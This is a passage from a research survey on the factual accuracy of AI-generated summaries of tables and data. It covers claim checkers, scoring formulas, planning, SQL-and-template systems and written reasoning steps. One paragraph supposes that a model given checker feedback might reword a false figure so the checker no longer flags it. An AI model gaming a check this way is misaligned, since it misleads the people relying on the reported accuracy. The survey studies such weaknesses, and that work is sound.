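Grok's fall from 0.84 to 0.27 is large enough to make the measurement somewhat suspect. Santillana warns that the system can record a score of zero when the claim extractor fails, for instance because of limits on how often it can run. This happened during the study and reversed one ranking until Santillana rescored the texts. Santillana doesn't attribute Grok's fall to this problem, but having people check the texts would help rule it out.

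Santillana did not use human judges to validate the scores, but did confirm that texts made only of true statements scored 1.0 and texts with deliberate errors scored 0.59. The choice of extractor mattered more on real texts. A simpler English extractor, which matches fixed word patterns, ranked the models similarly, but its scores for individual explanations had a correlation of only 0.50 with the language model's scores.

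Every score also depends on the kinds of fact the system looks for. In one case, a model said that a driver's teammate was Verstappen and that he had gained in the title race. Neither detail was in the data, but the extractor had no category for them, so the explanation got a perfect precision score. Similarly, a clinic checker with categories only for totals, growth rates and rankings would miss the new clinic in East. An executed checker also accepts claims that are true but misleading.

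The list of facts can also make the task too easy. Santillana fine-tuned small models on texts that filled the listed facts into fixed templates, and these models reached an F1 of about 0.98, well above any of the large models. Santillana notes that this score may come from imitating the templates and might not carry over to other kinds of text.

### Using the checker to revise the text

A checker with a complete list of facts can also guide revisions. In Santillana's method, a model writes an explanation, and the checker returns the contradicted claims and the missing facts. The model then revises the text, and the process repeats for a few rounds. This raised the precision of GPT-5.4 mini's English explanations from 0.640 to 0.881.

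The same kind of pattern-matching checker supplied the feedback and measured that improvement. The model may have corrected its errors, but it may also have reworded or removed claims until the checker stopped flagging them. For example, if a checker recognizes only the pattern "rose X%", changing an incorrect "rose 11%" to "climbed by roughly a ninth" would hide the error. The reported result also covers only precision, although the feedback included missing facts. An independent checker, or people who hadn't seen the feedback, could establish how much the texts improved.

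### Scoring the clinic summary

The table supports three of the seven claims in the clinic summary, which gives a precision of 3/7, or 0.43.

To calculate coverage, someone first has to decide which facts matter. Suppose they are these five:

| Fact | Stated correctly in the summary? |
|---|---|
| Visits reached 900 | Yes |
| Visits rose 12.5% | No, the summary gives 11% |
| East grew fastest | No, the summary names North |
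| South fell 4% | Yes |
| North accounted for 60% of the net rise (60 of 100 visits) | No |

Coverage is 2/5, or 0.40. East's 50 extra visits raise the precision but not the coverage, because they aren't on the list.

As the last fact shows, a summary must state a fact correctly to count as covering it. The summary contains "North" and "60%", but it presents 60% as North's growth rate. Zhang, Pan and colleagues, and also Lin and Tang, measure coverage by how similar a report's sentences are to a list of key points. A method like that could give the summary some credit for a fact it gets wrong.

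With these values, F1 is 2 × (3/7) × (2/5) / (3/7 + 2/5) = 12/29, or 0.41. A summary containing only "Visits reached 900" would have a precision of 1, a coverage of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.33. So the summary with three false claims has a higher F1 than the one with none.

This happens because the formula gives precision and coverage equal weight. Few readers of a clinic report would weight them equally, since a false growth rate can lead to a bad decision, while a reader who notices that a figure is missing can look it up. F1 also penalizes the unsupported claim about the new clinic as much as a contradicted figure.

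A common variant of the score adds a weight β, and values below 1 favor precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

| Text | Precision | Coverage | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clinic summary | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| "Visits reached 900" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

With β = 0.5, the short summary scores higher. The ranking reverses when β rises above about 0.73. The right value depends on how much harm a false claim would do, so the data can't determine it.

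The facts on the list can also have different weights. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Coverage is then the total weight of the facts a text includes, divided by the total weight of all the facts. If total growth had a weight of 1 and the other four clinic facts 0.5 each, the full summary's coverage would fall from 0.40 to 0.33, because it gets the growth wrong. Its F1 would be 0.38, still higher than the short summary's 0.29. Weighting makes the coverage score more sensible, but it doesn't increase the penalty for false claims.

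An editor could instead reject any summary with a contradicted claim and use coverage only to rank the rest. The full clinic summary would fail, and "Visits reached 900" would pass but rank below any accurate summary that stated two of the five facts. This strict rule needs a checker that seldom rejects true claims. If even GPT-OSS-120B's checker wrongly rejected 14 of 579 true statements, or 2.4%, about one in five entirely correct summaries with ten claims would fail, assuming independent errors.

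## Does computing the facts before writing reduce errors?

A checker does its calculations after a summary is written, but a system can also calculate first, so that the writing step starts from a result such as "12.5%" rather than two columns of visits. Such designs tend to change several things at once. A program does the arithmetic, a component selects the facts to report, and in some designs fixed wording replaces the model's own. Any of these changes could reduce errors alone, but most studies compare a system that has two or three of them with one that has none.

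Most of the studies in which people counted errors predate 2025 and used models far weaker than today's. Their error rates are out of date, but their comparisons still help show which change matters.

### Choosing the facts without calculating

A content plan lists the records that a text should mention, in order. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, trained a neural system that draws up a plan for a basketball report and then writes from it. If r is the table, z a plan and y the text, the probability of the text is

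p(y | r) = Σ p(z | r) × p(y | r, z)

where the sum runs over all possible plans. In practice the system picks one likely plan and writes from that. Each entry in a plan points to a single record, such as the Celtics' 105 points. To get plans for training, the researchers ran Wiseman and colleagues' fact extractor on human-written reports and kept the facts in the order it found them.

Each game had 628 records on average, far more than a report can mention. The researchers tested planning separately from a simpler selection mechanism, which weights each record according to the others in the table. They then used the same extractor to measure how many facts in the output matched the statistics, and how many facts from the human-written report appeared in the output.

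| Version | Facts that match the statistics | Facts from the human-written report |
|---|---|---|
| No selection or planning | 75.1% | 32.7% |
| Selection only | 80.6% | 35.2% |
| Planning only | 84.9% | 44.7% |
| Both | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Plan taken from the human-written report | 89.2% | 85.8% |

Crowdworkers also checked sentences about 30 games. Sentences from Puduppully and colleagues' system averaged 0.90 contradicted facts, down from 1.09 for Wiseman and colleagues' best system, and 4.90 supported facts, up from 3.19. The share of facts that were contradicted therefore fell from about 25% to 16%, mainly because the sentences contained more correct facts. Puduppully and colleagues don't claim that the drop in contradictions was statistically significant.

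Even when the plan came from a human-written report, about 11% of the facts in the output were wrong, so many errors arose during writing. One published output gives the Warriors a record of 10–2 and then, in the same sentence, calls the other team the Warriors. A plan also leaves any arithmetic to the writing model. For the clinic table, the plan could include North's 400 and 460 visits, but the model would still have to calculate the 15% increase.

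### Calculating before the model writes

In the same year, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*, had a program run two operations on every numeric column in basketball data. One subtracts one row's value from another's, and the other finds the row with the highest value. For a game that ended 95–94, these give the margin and the winner. As the network writes each word, a gate λ between 0 and 1 balances the results against the original records:

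context = (1 − λ) × results + λ × records

Another layer sorts the margins into five groups to guide verb choice. The system wrote "edge" only when the margin was small and "rout" only when it was more than ten points.

Three annotators checked 50 headlines and 45 sentences from longer reports. The table gives the average number of faulty facts per headline or report sample.

| System | Headlines: derived facts contradicted | Headlines: copied facts contradicted | Headlines: unsupported facts | Reports: derived facts contradicted | Reports: copied facts contradicted |
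|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operations | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 3.75 |
| Results added as extra input | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 5.55 |
| Extra input and grouped margins | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| Full system | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.24 |

The version with extra input is the most informative, because it uses the ordinary network and only adds the calculated results to the table. This cut contradicted derived facts by about half. But unsupported facts in the headlines tripled, and contradicted copied facts in the reports rose by almost half, perhaps because the network had more numbers to mix up. The full system did better on every measure, so both the arithmetic and the way the system used the results mattered. The error counts are small, since 0.16 per headline is only eight errors in 50 headlines.

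### Logical forms

A logical form is a small program that expresses one fact about a table and returns true or false. For the three regional rows of the clinic table, one could be:

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; 2025 } ; region } ; North } = True`

Read from the inside out, the program finds the row with the most visits in 2025, looks up that row's region and tests whether the region is North. Here a model writes the sentence from the program, whereas a checker that executes programs derives them from finished sentences.

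*Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) collected 10,753 descriptions of Wikipedia tables with matching logical forms. Workers wrote each description and answered questions about it, and the researchers built the form from the answers. They kept only forms that returned true. GPT-2, fine-tuned to turn these forms into sentences, produced factually correct sentences 82.4% of the time in a human evaluation of 500 examples. The best earlier model that worked from the table alone reached 20.2%.

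This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of execution alone. Each logical form came from a sentence that a person had already written, so it contained the chosen fact, the calculation and the answer. GPT-2 only had to put the forms into words, and it still got more than one in six wrong. Two computer science students checked whether 200 of the sentences expressed the meaning of their logical forms, and accepted 73%. In an example from *Improving Logical-Level Natural Language Generation with Topic-Conditioned Data Augmentation* (2021), a version of GPT-2 with less training wrote 1991 instead of 1995, possibly because "1991" appeared several times in the logical form.

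*Automatic Logical Forms improve fidelity in Table-to-Text generation* replaces the handmade forms with generated ones. Its system generates several forms, runs them on the table, discards any that return false, and gives the most probable remaining form to GPT-2. Fidelity was 67% higher (relative) than in a comparable system without logical forms.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of fact selection by giving some versions only the values that the sentence should use. Selection alone helped, and logical forms helped further. However, the values came from the human-made forms, and about 21% were inferred, such as an average attendance of 52,500, so the selected values sometimes included the result of the calculation. The paper ranks automatic fact selection as the largest remaining problem, ahead of wording the sentences and producing the forms.

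Training on logical forms can help even if the system never runs one while writing. In *PLoG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) automatically generated hundreds of thousands of true logical forms and trained models to produce them from tables. They then fine-tuned the same models to write sentences directly. Three annotators judged 200 sentences per model on each of two datasets: LogicNLG, which gives the model whole columns, and ContLog, which gives it only the relevant cells.

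| Model | LogicNLG: correct without / with training on forms | ContLog: correct without / with training on forms |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 40.5% / 40.0% | 58.0% / 71.5% |
| T5-large | 55.0% / 66.0% | 70.5% / 79.0% |
| BART-large | 49.5% / 67.5% | 56.5% / 74.5% |

All the models, including those without the extra training, also received precomputed ranks, sums and averages. BART-large gained 18 points on both datasets, although only 50% to 62% of the logical forms it generated were valid and true. Most of the failures were misspelled functions or mismatched brackets. No verifiable intermediate computation existed when the models wrote their sentences, so the improvement can't have come from one.

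### Assembling a program for each sentence

*MURMUR* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used a search to build the program one step at a time. Each step is a Python function with fixed input and output types, and a grammar allows only steps whose types fit together. For instance, the search can filter a table and then average a column, but it can't average a true-or-false answer. A trained scorer ranks the possible steps, and the search keeps the 20 best partial programs. A program is complete when it ends in a test that returns true. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, then turns the program into a sentence.

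Two experts judged 40 sentences from this system and 40 that OPT-175B had written directly from the tables.

| Judgment | Direct prompting | MURMUR |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| Partly correct | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Incorrect | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Ungrammatical | 12.5% | 5.0% |

The share of fully correct sentences almost doubled, but the share of incorrect ones stayed the same. Since every program had returned true, most of those errors probably arose when OPT-175B put the programs into words.

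Saha and colleagues also tested a version of their method on WebNLG, which requires no calculations. The model writes a sentence for each fact and then merges the sentences in pairs, while a scorer picks the best version at each step. Omissions fell from 1.64 to 0.73 per text and hallucinations from 0.77 to 0.43, so breaking the writing into steps can reduce errors even when there is nothing to calculate.

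In program-aided generation, the language model itself writes the program. *ReportGPT* (Cecchi and Babkin, 2024) describes such a system from J.P. Morgan. GPT-4 receives a table's title and its row and column headers, and writes short programs from twelve operations such as `sum`, `diff` and `proportion`. An interpreter runs them, and GPT-4 writes a sentence from each program and its result. The user sees each sentence beside its program and accepts or rejects the pair. Accepted pairs become examples for the next round.

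The researchers compared three ways of producing the programs. Many of the test tables lacked a descriptive title, so the researchers wrote titles for 20 tables and repeated the test. Annotators marked a sentence as a hallucination if it was wrong or didn't match its program. In a separate test, two people ranked accepted sentences by how insightful they were, with 1 as the best rank.

| Source of programs | Accepted: original tables / with titles | Hallucinations: original tables / with titles | Program errors: original tables / with titles | Average rank |
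|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a grammar | 84% / 98% | 18% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 2.23 |
| GPT-4 | 61% / 89% | 18% / 3% | 19% / 8% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4, after writing questions about the table | 32% / 62% | 22% / 11% | 43% / 27% | 1.71 |

The figures for random choice on the original tables add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong. Still, adding titles coincided with a large fall in hallucinations for all three methods. A program can give GPT-4 the right number without indicating what it measures. The study includes no version without programs, so it can't show that running them reduced errors.

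### FACTS: queries joined to templates

Yuan, Shabani and Liu (2025), in *FACTS*, took the language model out of the final writing step. Their system receives a user's question and the table's schema, meaning the names and types of its columns. It produces SQL queries and a template in Jinja2, a language for texts with slots, loops and conditions. GPT-4o mini drafts everything in three stages:

1. **Guided questions and filtering rules.** The model proposes up to ten, one at a time. They clarify which columns the answer needs and which rows to leave out, such as expenses in a summary of income.
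2. **SQL queries.** The model turns the accepted questions and rules into a query, and a local database runs it. If the query fails or returns nothing, the model gets the error and tries again.
3. **Jinja2 template.** The model writes a text with slots for the columns that the query returns. If the slots and columns don't match, it revises the query and the template together.

GPT-4o mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 vote on the draft at every stage. Each answers yes or no with a short reason, and the majority decides. After a rejection, the drafting model receives the reasons and can revise each draft up to three times. The three models also vote on the finished summary.

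In one published example, a user asks for the names of all documents that use templates of type "BK". The voters accept two guided questions, both asking whether to count only templates that are currently in effect. Nobody answers them, and the query joins the document and template tables, selects type BK and does not filter by date. Its result agrees with the reference text, but the example shows that a valid query can rest on an unconfirmed interpretation of the user's request.

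The query and template work on any table with the same columns, so the system can summarize a hundred yearly tables without calling a language model each time. However, the template's fixed words may not suit the new data. Another published template begins with "The three accounts with the highest savings balances are" and then lists up to three rows, so the word "three" would be false for a table with two accounts.

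### What the FACTS scores measure

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on three datasets of questions about tables. FeTaQA has short answers, QTSumm has paragraph-length ones, and QFMTS questions often require several tables. Their baselines include DirectSumm, in which a model writes from the full table; Reason-then-Summ, in which it first lists the relevant facts; and SPaGe, which executes a structured plan. The results table gives scores for BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also credits synonyms and different forms of a word.

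| Dataset and metric | FACTS | FACTS with only GPT-4o mini voting | Query and template in a single call | SPaGe | Reason-then-Summ | DirectSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA, BLEU | 32.6 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 29.8 |
| FeTaQA, ROUGE-L | 58.9 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| FeTaQA, METEOR | 67.7 | 66.0 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| QTSumm, BLEU | 21.9 | 20.1 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
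| QTSumm, ROUGE-L | 45.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| QTSumm, METEOR | 51.3 | 50.5 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| QFMTS, BLEU | 46.0 | 45.4 | 35.4 | 45.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 |
| QFMTS, ROUGE-L | 70.8 | 70.5 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| QFMTS, METEOR | 73.2 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 66.2 | 62.8 |

FACTS scores best in six of the nine comparisons and second in the other three, but all three metrics measure overlap with a reference text. The system's prompt also contained three sample summaries from the dataset to make its style match the references, which can raise overlap without making any figure more accurate. The summary in the BK example gives the right number of documents and the right names, but scores only 83.2 on BLEU because of small differences in wording.

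The paper does not measure factual accuracy directly. No person checked the summaries for errors, and no program compared their figures with the tables. The closest measure is the pass rate, the share of SQL queries that run without an error, but a query can run and still divide by the wrong year's figure. The models that vote on the finished summary are asked about accuracy, but their prompt contains only the schema, the question and the summary, so they can't tell whether a figure is right. The vote also sends the summary's figures to outside models, although the paper promotes the system as exposing only schemas.

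In the ablation (a test with parts of the system removed), GPT-4o mini wrote the query and template in a single call, without guided questions, voting or revisions. The pass rate fell from 100% to 83.2%, and every overlap score fell too. Both versions execute SQL and fill a template, so this comparison can't show what execution adds. But execution and templates were not enough for a good score, since the single-call version scored well below DirectSumm, which runs no queries, on QTSumm.

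### From query to sentence in the clinic table

Suppose a user asks how clinic visits changed in 2025. This query runs on all four rows of the table, including the total:

```sql
SELECT region, visits_2025 AS visits,
       ROUND(100.0 * (visits_2025 - visits_2024) / visits_2024, 1) AS growth
FROM clinic_table
ORDER BY growth DESC;
```

It returns:

| region | visits | growth |
|---|---|---|
| East | 200 | 33.3 |
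| North | 460 | 15.0 |
| Total | 900 | 12.5 |
| South | 240 | −4.0 |

A simplified template could take the first two slots from the Total row and the others from the highest row that isn't the total:

`Visits rose {growth}% to {visits}. {region} grew fastest, up {growth}%.`

The finished text is "Visits rose 12.5% to 900. East grew fastest, up 33.3%." Each figure meets Datta and colleagues' condition, because the query is the executable path that produced it. The three contradicted claims are gone: the text gives the correct growth rate for the total, names East instead of North as the fastest-growing region, and omits the false 60% figure for North. North's true rate of 15% stays in the result table unless someone adds a sentence for it. The template also has no slot for a new clinic.

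Earlier designs would have prevented fewer of these errors.

| What the writing step receives | "Visits rose 11%" | "North grew fastest" | "North rose 60%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A content plan that points to cells | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Subtractions and highest values only | Still possible | Still possible, since North has the most visits | Still possible, since 60 may be one of the results |
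| The query result, for a model to put into words | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The query result, for the template | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

A model that puts the result into words could still attach a figure to the wrong region, or add the new clinic. The template prevents this only if the query is right. A system that saw only the column names, as FACTS does, might include the Total row when summing the regions and write "Visits rose 12.5% to 1,800", which gives the right growth rate but doubles the number of visits. If someone reused the template in a year when visits fell by 3%, it would produce "Visits rose −3%" unless it had a condition for choosing the verb.

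### Templates and rules that a model writes

Handwritten templates have a strong record of accuracy. Wiseman and colleagues' template system fills in eight sentences for each game. When Puduppully and colleagues tested it, 99.9% of the facts in its output matched the statistics. People found 0.21 contradictions per sentence in its reports, 0.90 in the neural planner's, and 0.28 in human-written ones. But readers found the template's reports less coherent than the planner's, and somebody had to decide in advance what every report would contain.

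A language model can now write a rule-based data-to-text system. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had Llama 3 70B write Python rules for WebNLG. For each training example that no existing rule covered, the model wrote code to turn the data into the reference text. The code was accepted if its output came within a few characters of the reference. Otherwise the model received the error and tried again. This produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours, and artificial examples led to about 110,000 more. The finished generator runs without a language model, picking a rule that matches the relations in the data or splitting the data among several rules.

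Five experts checked the output for 75 examples, with one expert for each text.

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, prompted directly | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 33% | 20% | 19% |
| Python rules written by Llama 3 70B | 13% | 4% | 8% |

The rules were clearly better than BART, but they produced more major hallucinations than the model that wrote them, in about ten texts compared with five. That difference could be due to chance. Still, ordinary code can produce unfaithful text if a rule contains an unsupported phrase. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of these phrases came from the artificial examples, whose reference texts Llama 3 had also written.

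Errors in a rule are easy to repair. An experienced programmer fixed five of them in about three minutes each, and each fix applies to every later text that uses the rule. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), several language-model agents design, write and test the generator from the data alone, without human-written reference texts. That removes one source of unsupported phrases, though the agents can still introduce their own.

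### Using queries to find more facts

Queries can also help a system decide what to report. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (2026) builds reports from "atomic insights", which are records with nine fields, including an SQL query, its result and a description in words. The system then combines two or more of these records into a composite insight, which has a confidence score and keeps the queries and results as evidence.

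For the clinic table, one atomic insight could be that total visits grew 12.5%, and another that East's visits grew 33.3%. A composite could say that East grew faster than visits overall, which the two results support. But the paper also allows causal composites, so the same two results could be attached to the claim that East's growth caused the overall rise, although North gained more visits. Attaching a query to each part makes the figures traceable but doesn't prove the claim that combines them.

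*DataSTORM* (2026) explores a database in up to five rounds, with two queries in the first round and five in each later one. On InsightBench, a test that lists the insights a system should find, its recall was 14.8% higher than that of AgentPoirot, an earlier system, with GPT-4o as the judge. With Qwen3 30B as the judge, the gain was 19.4%. The benchmark's original judge, Llama 3, gave almost every insight 7 out of 10, a score copied from its instructions, so its ratings were unusable.

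These gains are in coverage. Each listed insight gets the score of its best match in the output, so adding false insights doesn't lower a system's score, and running more queries gives it more chances to find a match.

### Separating calculation, selection and wording

The main comparisons differ in what they changed.

| Comparison | Calculation | Choice of facts | Fixed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
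| Puduppully and colleagues: content plan or none | Same | Changed | Same |
| Nie and colleagues: results as extra input or none | Changed | Same | Same |
| Chen and colleagues: human-made logical forms or table only | Changed | Changed | Same |
| Saha and colleagues: assembled programs or direct prompting | Changed | Changed | Same |
| Yuan and colleagues: FACTS or DirectSumm | Changed | Changed | Changed |
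| Warczyński and colleagues: written rules or direct prompting | Same | Same | Changed |

Only Nie and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of calculation, and it used a small network from 2018 that had trouble working out which team had won. Current models can do simple subtraction, such as 95 minus 94, so precomputed results would probably help them less on a table as small as the clinic's and more on a table with thousands of rows, where models lose data.

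There is more evidence for choosing the facts before writing, but part of the benefit is fuller coverage, and several studies used facts selected from human-written texts, whereas a real system has to select them itself. Fixed wording worked best when people wrote it for a narrow subject. When Llama 3 wrote the rules for the wording, the resulting text was no more faithful than prose the model wrote directly.

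An up-to-date test of the effect of calculation alone would give one model the same selected cells twice, once with the calculated results added and once without. People would then mark the errors in both sets of summaries without knowing which was which. FACTS could supply the queries, but its published scores can't replace this human marking.

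## Do written-out calculation steps make a summary more accurate?

A system that can't run queries can still ask the model to write out its calculation before the summary. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, and developers train reasoning models to produce such text before every answer. For the growth in total clinic visits, a reasoning trace could read:

> Total visits were 800 in 2024 and 900 in 2025. The increase is 900 − 800 = 100. As a share of 2024, that is 100 / 800 = 12.5%.

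No program has run these steps.

### How steps could help and how they could fail

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so without a trace it has to produce "12.5%" almost at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing intermediate results lets a model store them, build on them, and take more steps on harder problems. The trace also puts 800 and 900 next to where the model needs them, which may prevent some of the errors that occur when a value is far from its header. A reader can also check the written steps.

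The steps may be wrong, however, or the answer may not depend on them. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Faithfulness in this sense concerns the model's computation, not the source data. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it in terms of whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the trace or bypasses it.

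Either failure could produce the clinic summary's 11%. A model might write "100 / 900 = 11.1%" and copy the result, or it might write the correct 12.5% but put 11% in the summary.

### EpiNarrate: a block of workings before each bullet

Datta and colleagues tested written steps on real data summaries. Their system, EpiNarrate, writes reports for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where research teams project hospitalizations and deaths under different vaccination policies. The system uses Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and works in five stages:

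1. **Scenario axes.** The model reads the scenario descriptions and lists the ways in which they differ. The round for 2025–26 has two axes: who should get a booster (nobody, high-risk groups or everyone eligible) and when the campaign starts (mid-August or late June). Together they give five scenarios, because timing is irrelevant without a campaign.
2. **Partial order.** A partial order ranks some items relative to each other but not all. Here it places timing beneath the choice of target group. The system may therefore average over start dates within one policy, but may not mix different policies when it compares them with no campaign.
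3. **Valid comparisons.** The system may compare two scenarios that differ on exactly one axis, the no-campaign scenario with a group that shares a feature, or two groups that match on every other axis. For each comparison, a program calculates the percentage change, 100 × (B − A) / |A|.
4. **Fact selection.** To find notable facts about individual states, the system estimates what each figure would be if only regional and category-wide patterns mattered, and picks those furthest from the estimate. Expert reviewers thought a third of the top 15 were interesting enough to keep.
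5. **Writing.** The model writes the summary in bullets, with a block of four fields before each one.

The table explains the fields, with an example based on the clinic data.

| Field | Content | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| ROWS | The comparisons that the bullet will use | Total visits, 2024 and 2025 |
| VALUES | Figures copied from those rows | 800, 900, +12.5% |
| CALC | Any further arithmetic | 900 − 800 = 100 |
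| CHECK | Confirmation that every number in the bullet appears above | 12.5% and 100 both appear |

The system removes the blocks from the finished summary and saves them as a log. A program then lists any comparison that no block cites.

These blocks contain less calculation than their format suggests, because a program has already worked out the percentages. In the published example, the CALC field contains "N/A", and the CHECK line confirms only that the comparisons are present. So the block is more likely to prevent copying errors and unsupported claims than arithmetic mistakes.

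### What the ablation measured

Datta and colleagues removed the system's components one at a time. The full system's scores in this ablation match its scores for the 2025–26 round, so the ablation apparently covers a single report.

Without the partial order, coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.28. To calculate this score, a model lists the findings in an expert-written report, then gives the summary one point for each finding it covers and half a point for each it partly covers. The full system covered four of seven findings and partly covered the other three, which gives 5.5/7. A score of 0.28 corresponds to about two findings. The paper reports that the remaining claims were numerically correct, so the partial order helped the system choose what to say.

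Without the block of workings, the share of verified numerical claims fell from 100% to 70%, and coverage fell to 0.52. But the number of claims rose from 30 to 46, so about 32 were verified, compared with 30 with the block, and about 14 failed verification. If those 14 were wrong, the block improved the summary mainly by leading the model to leave them out.

Some of the drop to 70% may come from correct figures that became harder to verify when the block was removed. The verifier is a language model that looks for each number in the comparison table, the expert report and the log of blocks. If a summary says that a policy would avert 78,487 hospitalizations, the verifier can easily confirm this when the log contains "208,683 − 130,196 = 78,487". Without the log, it has to find both numbers and guess the operation. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may reject a correct figure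 when it can't trace the arithmetic.

The verifier may also accept a wrong figure because the model wrote it in the log first. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested a similar weakness by planting a wrong intermediate number in solutions to mathematics problems. When the final answer was right, three model judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, the same rates as for the unaltered ones. When only the final answer was wrong, they accepted between 18% and 71%. For two of the judges, acceptance was higher when the wrong value ran consistently through the solution, reaching 54% for one of them.

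The EpiNarrate summary that scored 100% contradicts itself. According to one bullet, deaths would increase by 2.6% if the policy changed from boosters for high-risk groups in August to boosters for all ages in June. According to the next, widening the target group and starting earlier each reduce deaths by at least 2%. The 2.6% figure probably belongs to the opposite change, from all ages to high-risk groups only. Looking the number up in the log wouldn't reveal this error, because the number does appear there.

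### EpiNarrate against direct prompting

The full evaluation covers three rounds. The table gives the share of numerical claims the verifier accepted, the number of claims, and the coverage.

| System | Round 17 | Round 18 | Round 19 (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNarrate | 100% of 26; 0.62 | 89% of 34; 0.44 | 100% of 30; 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted directly | 100% of 15; 0.28 | 88% of 28; 0.40 | 100% of 13; 0.35 |
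| Step-by-step reasoning, one prompt | 83% of 6; 0.50 | 12% of 8; 0.00 | 0% of 4; 0.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, several prompts | 40% of 5; 0.00 | 0% of 5; 0.00 | 60% of 5; 0.42 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as EpiNarrate without the required block. The one-point gap in Round 18 is too small to matter and may be a reporting error. Neither percentage is possible with its stated number of claims, but both would be if swapped, since 25 of 28 is 89% and 30 of 34 is 88%. GPT-5.5's results also show that the verifier can confirm figures without a log, although GPT-5.5's figures may have been easier to trace.

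EpiNarrate's clearer advantage is that it made more claims and covered more of the experts' findings than GPT-5.5, with a smaller model. But the inputs also differed, because GPT-5.5 received a random sample of the projections while EpiNarrate's model received comparisons that the system had already calculated.

The two systems that relied on step-by-step reasoning without these comparisons each had only about a third of their claims verified across the three rounds. Written steps were not enough to make these summaries accurate, but the evaluation did not test the same models without them, so they may still have helped a little.

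### Reasoning strategies for summarizing documents

In a broader test, Yuan and Zhang (2025, *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*) gave GPT-4.1 either a plain instruction or one of eight reasoning strategies, such as thinking step by step, extracting key sentences first or revising a draft. They also gave the plain instruction to the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. Each system summarized 100 examples from each of eight datasets. Seven contain documents such as news articles and novels, and the eighth contains the scientific tables that Moosavi and colleagues collected.

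Two automatic scores were used. BERTScore measures a summary's quality by how similar its meaning is to a reference text, and AlignScore measures faithfulness by using a trained model to estimate whether the source supports the summary. Across the 12 systems, those with higher BERTScores tended to have lower AlignScores (correlation −0.685). Most of the eight strategies had a BERTScore of 85 to 86 and an AlignScore of 60 to 62. GPT-5 had a lower BERTScore (82.5) but a higher AlignScore (72.9). GPT-4.1 with the plain instruction did well on both, with a BERTScore of 85.2 and an AlignScore of 72.2.

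This suggests that asking for written reasoning can make a summary less faithful, but the detailed results raise doubts. The faithfulness scores for step-by-step reasoning are identical in the table for prompts without sample summaries and the table for prompts with two, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. Step-by-step reasoning scored 11 points below the plain instruction without samples and 3 points above it with them. The scores for long documents are also odd. Without samples, they all fall either between 38 and 51 or between 78 and 82, and adding two samples to the plain instruction lowered its score from 80 to 37.

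The results for tables are also unclear. The paper describes AlignScore results as close to 98–100% for every method, but the scores it reports without samples range from 76% to 99%. Like entailment metrics, AlignScore can miss errors in derived figures.

Two doctoral students rated the faithfulness of five systems from 1 to 5. On average, they gave GPT-5 4.42 and extracting sentences first 3.98, while a model judge gave the same two systems 4.96 and 4.99. The five systems did not include step-by-step reasoning, so no person checked whether it helped.

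An intermediate text can introduce an error into a summary. For example, a guide to cutting vegetables recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. One strategy summarized sections of the guide first and then combined the results, and its final summary applied the two-to-three-inch rule to all pieces. A trace that recorded North's change as "+60" without a unit could cause a similar error.

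More reasoning did not reliably help either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting, its AlignScore fell on all three datasets they tested. On tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.989 with no reasoning, 0.994 with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, and 0.987 with a limit of 1,024. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about a simulated grid. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of its answers without reasoning and in 4.8% to 5.0% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it.

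Most of this work tests whether a model can shorten or report what its source already contains. Written-out steps can help more when the model must calculate something, so the results don't rule out a benefit for calculated figures.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

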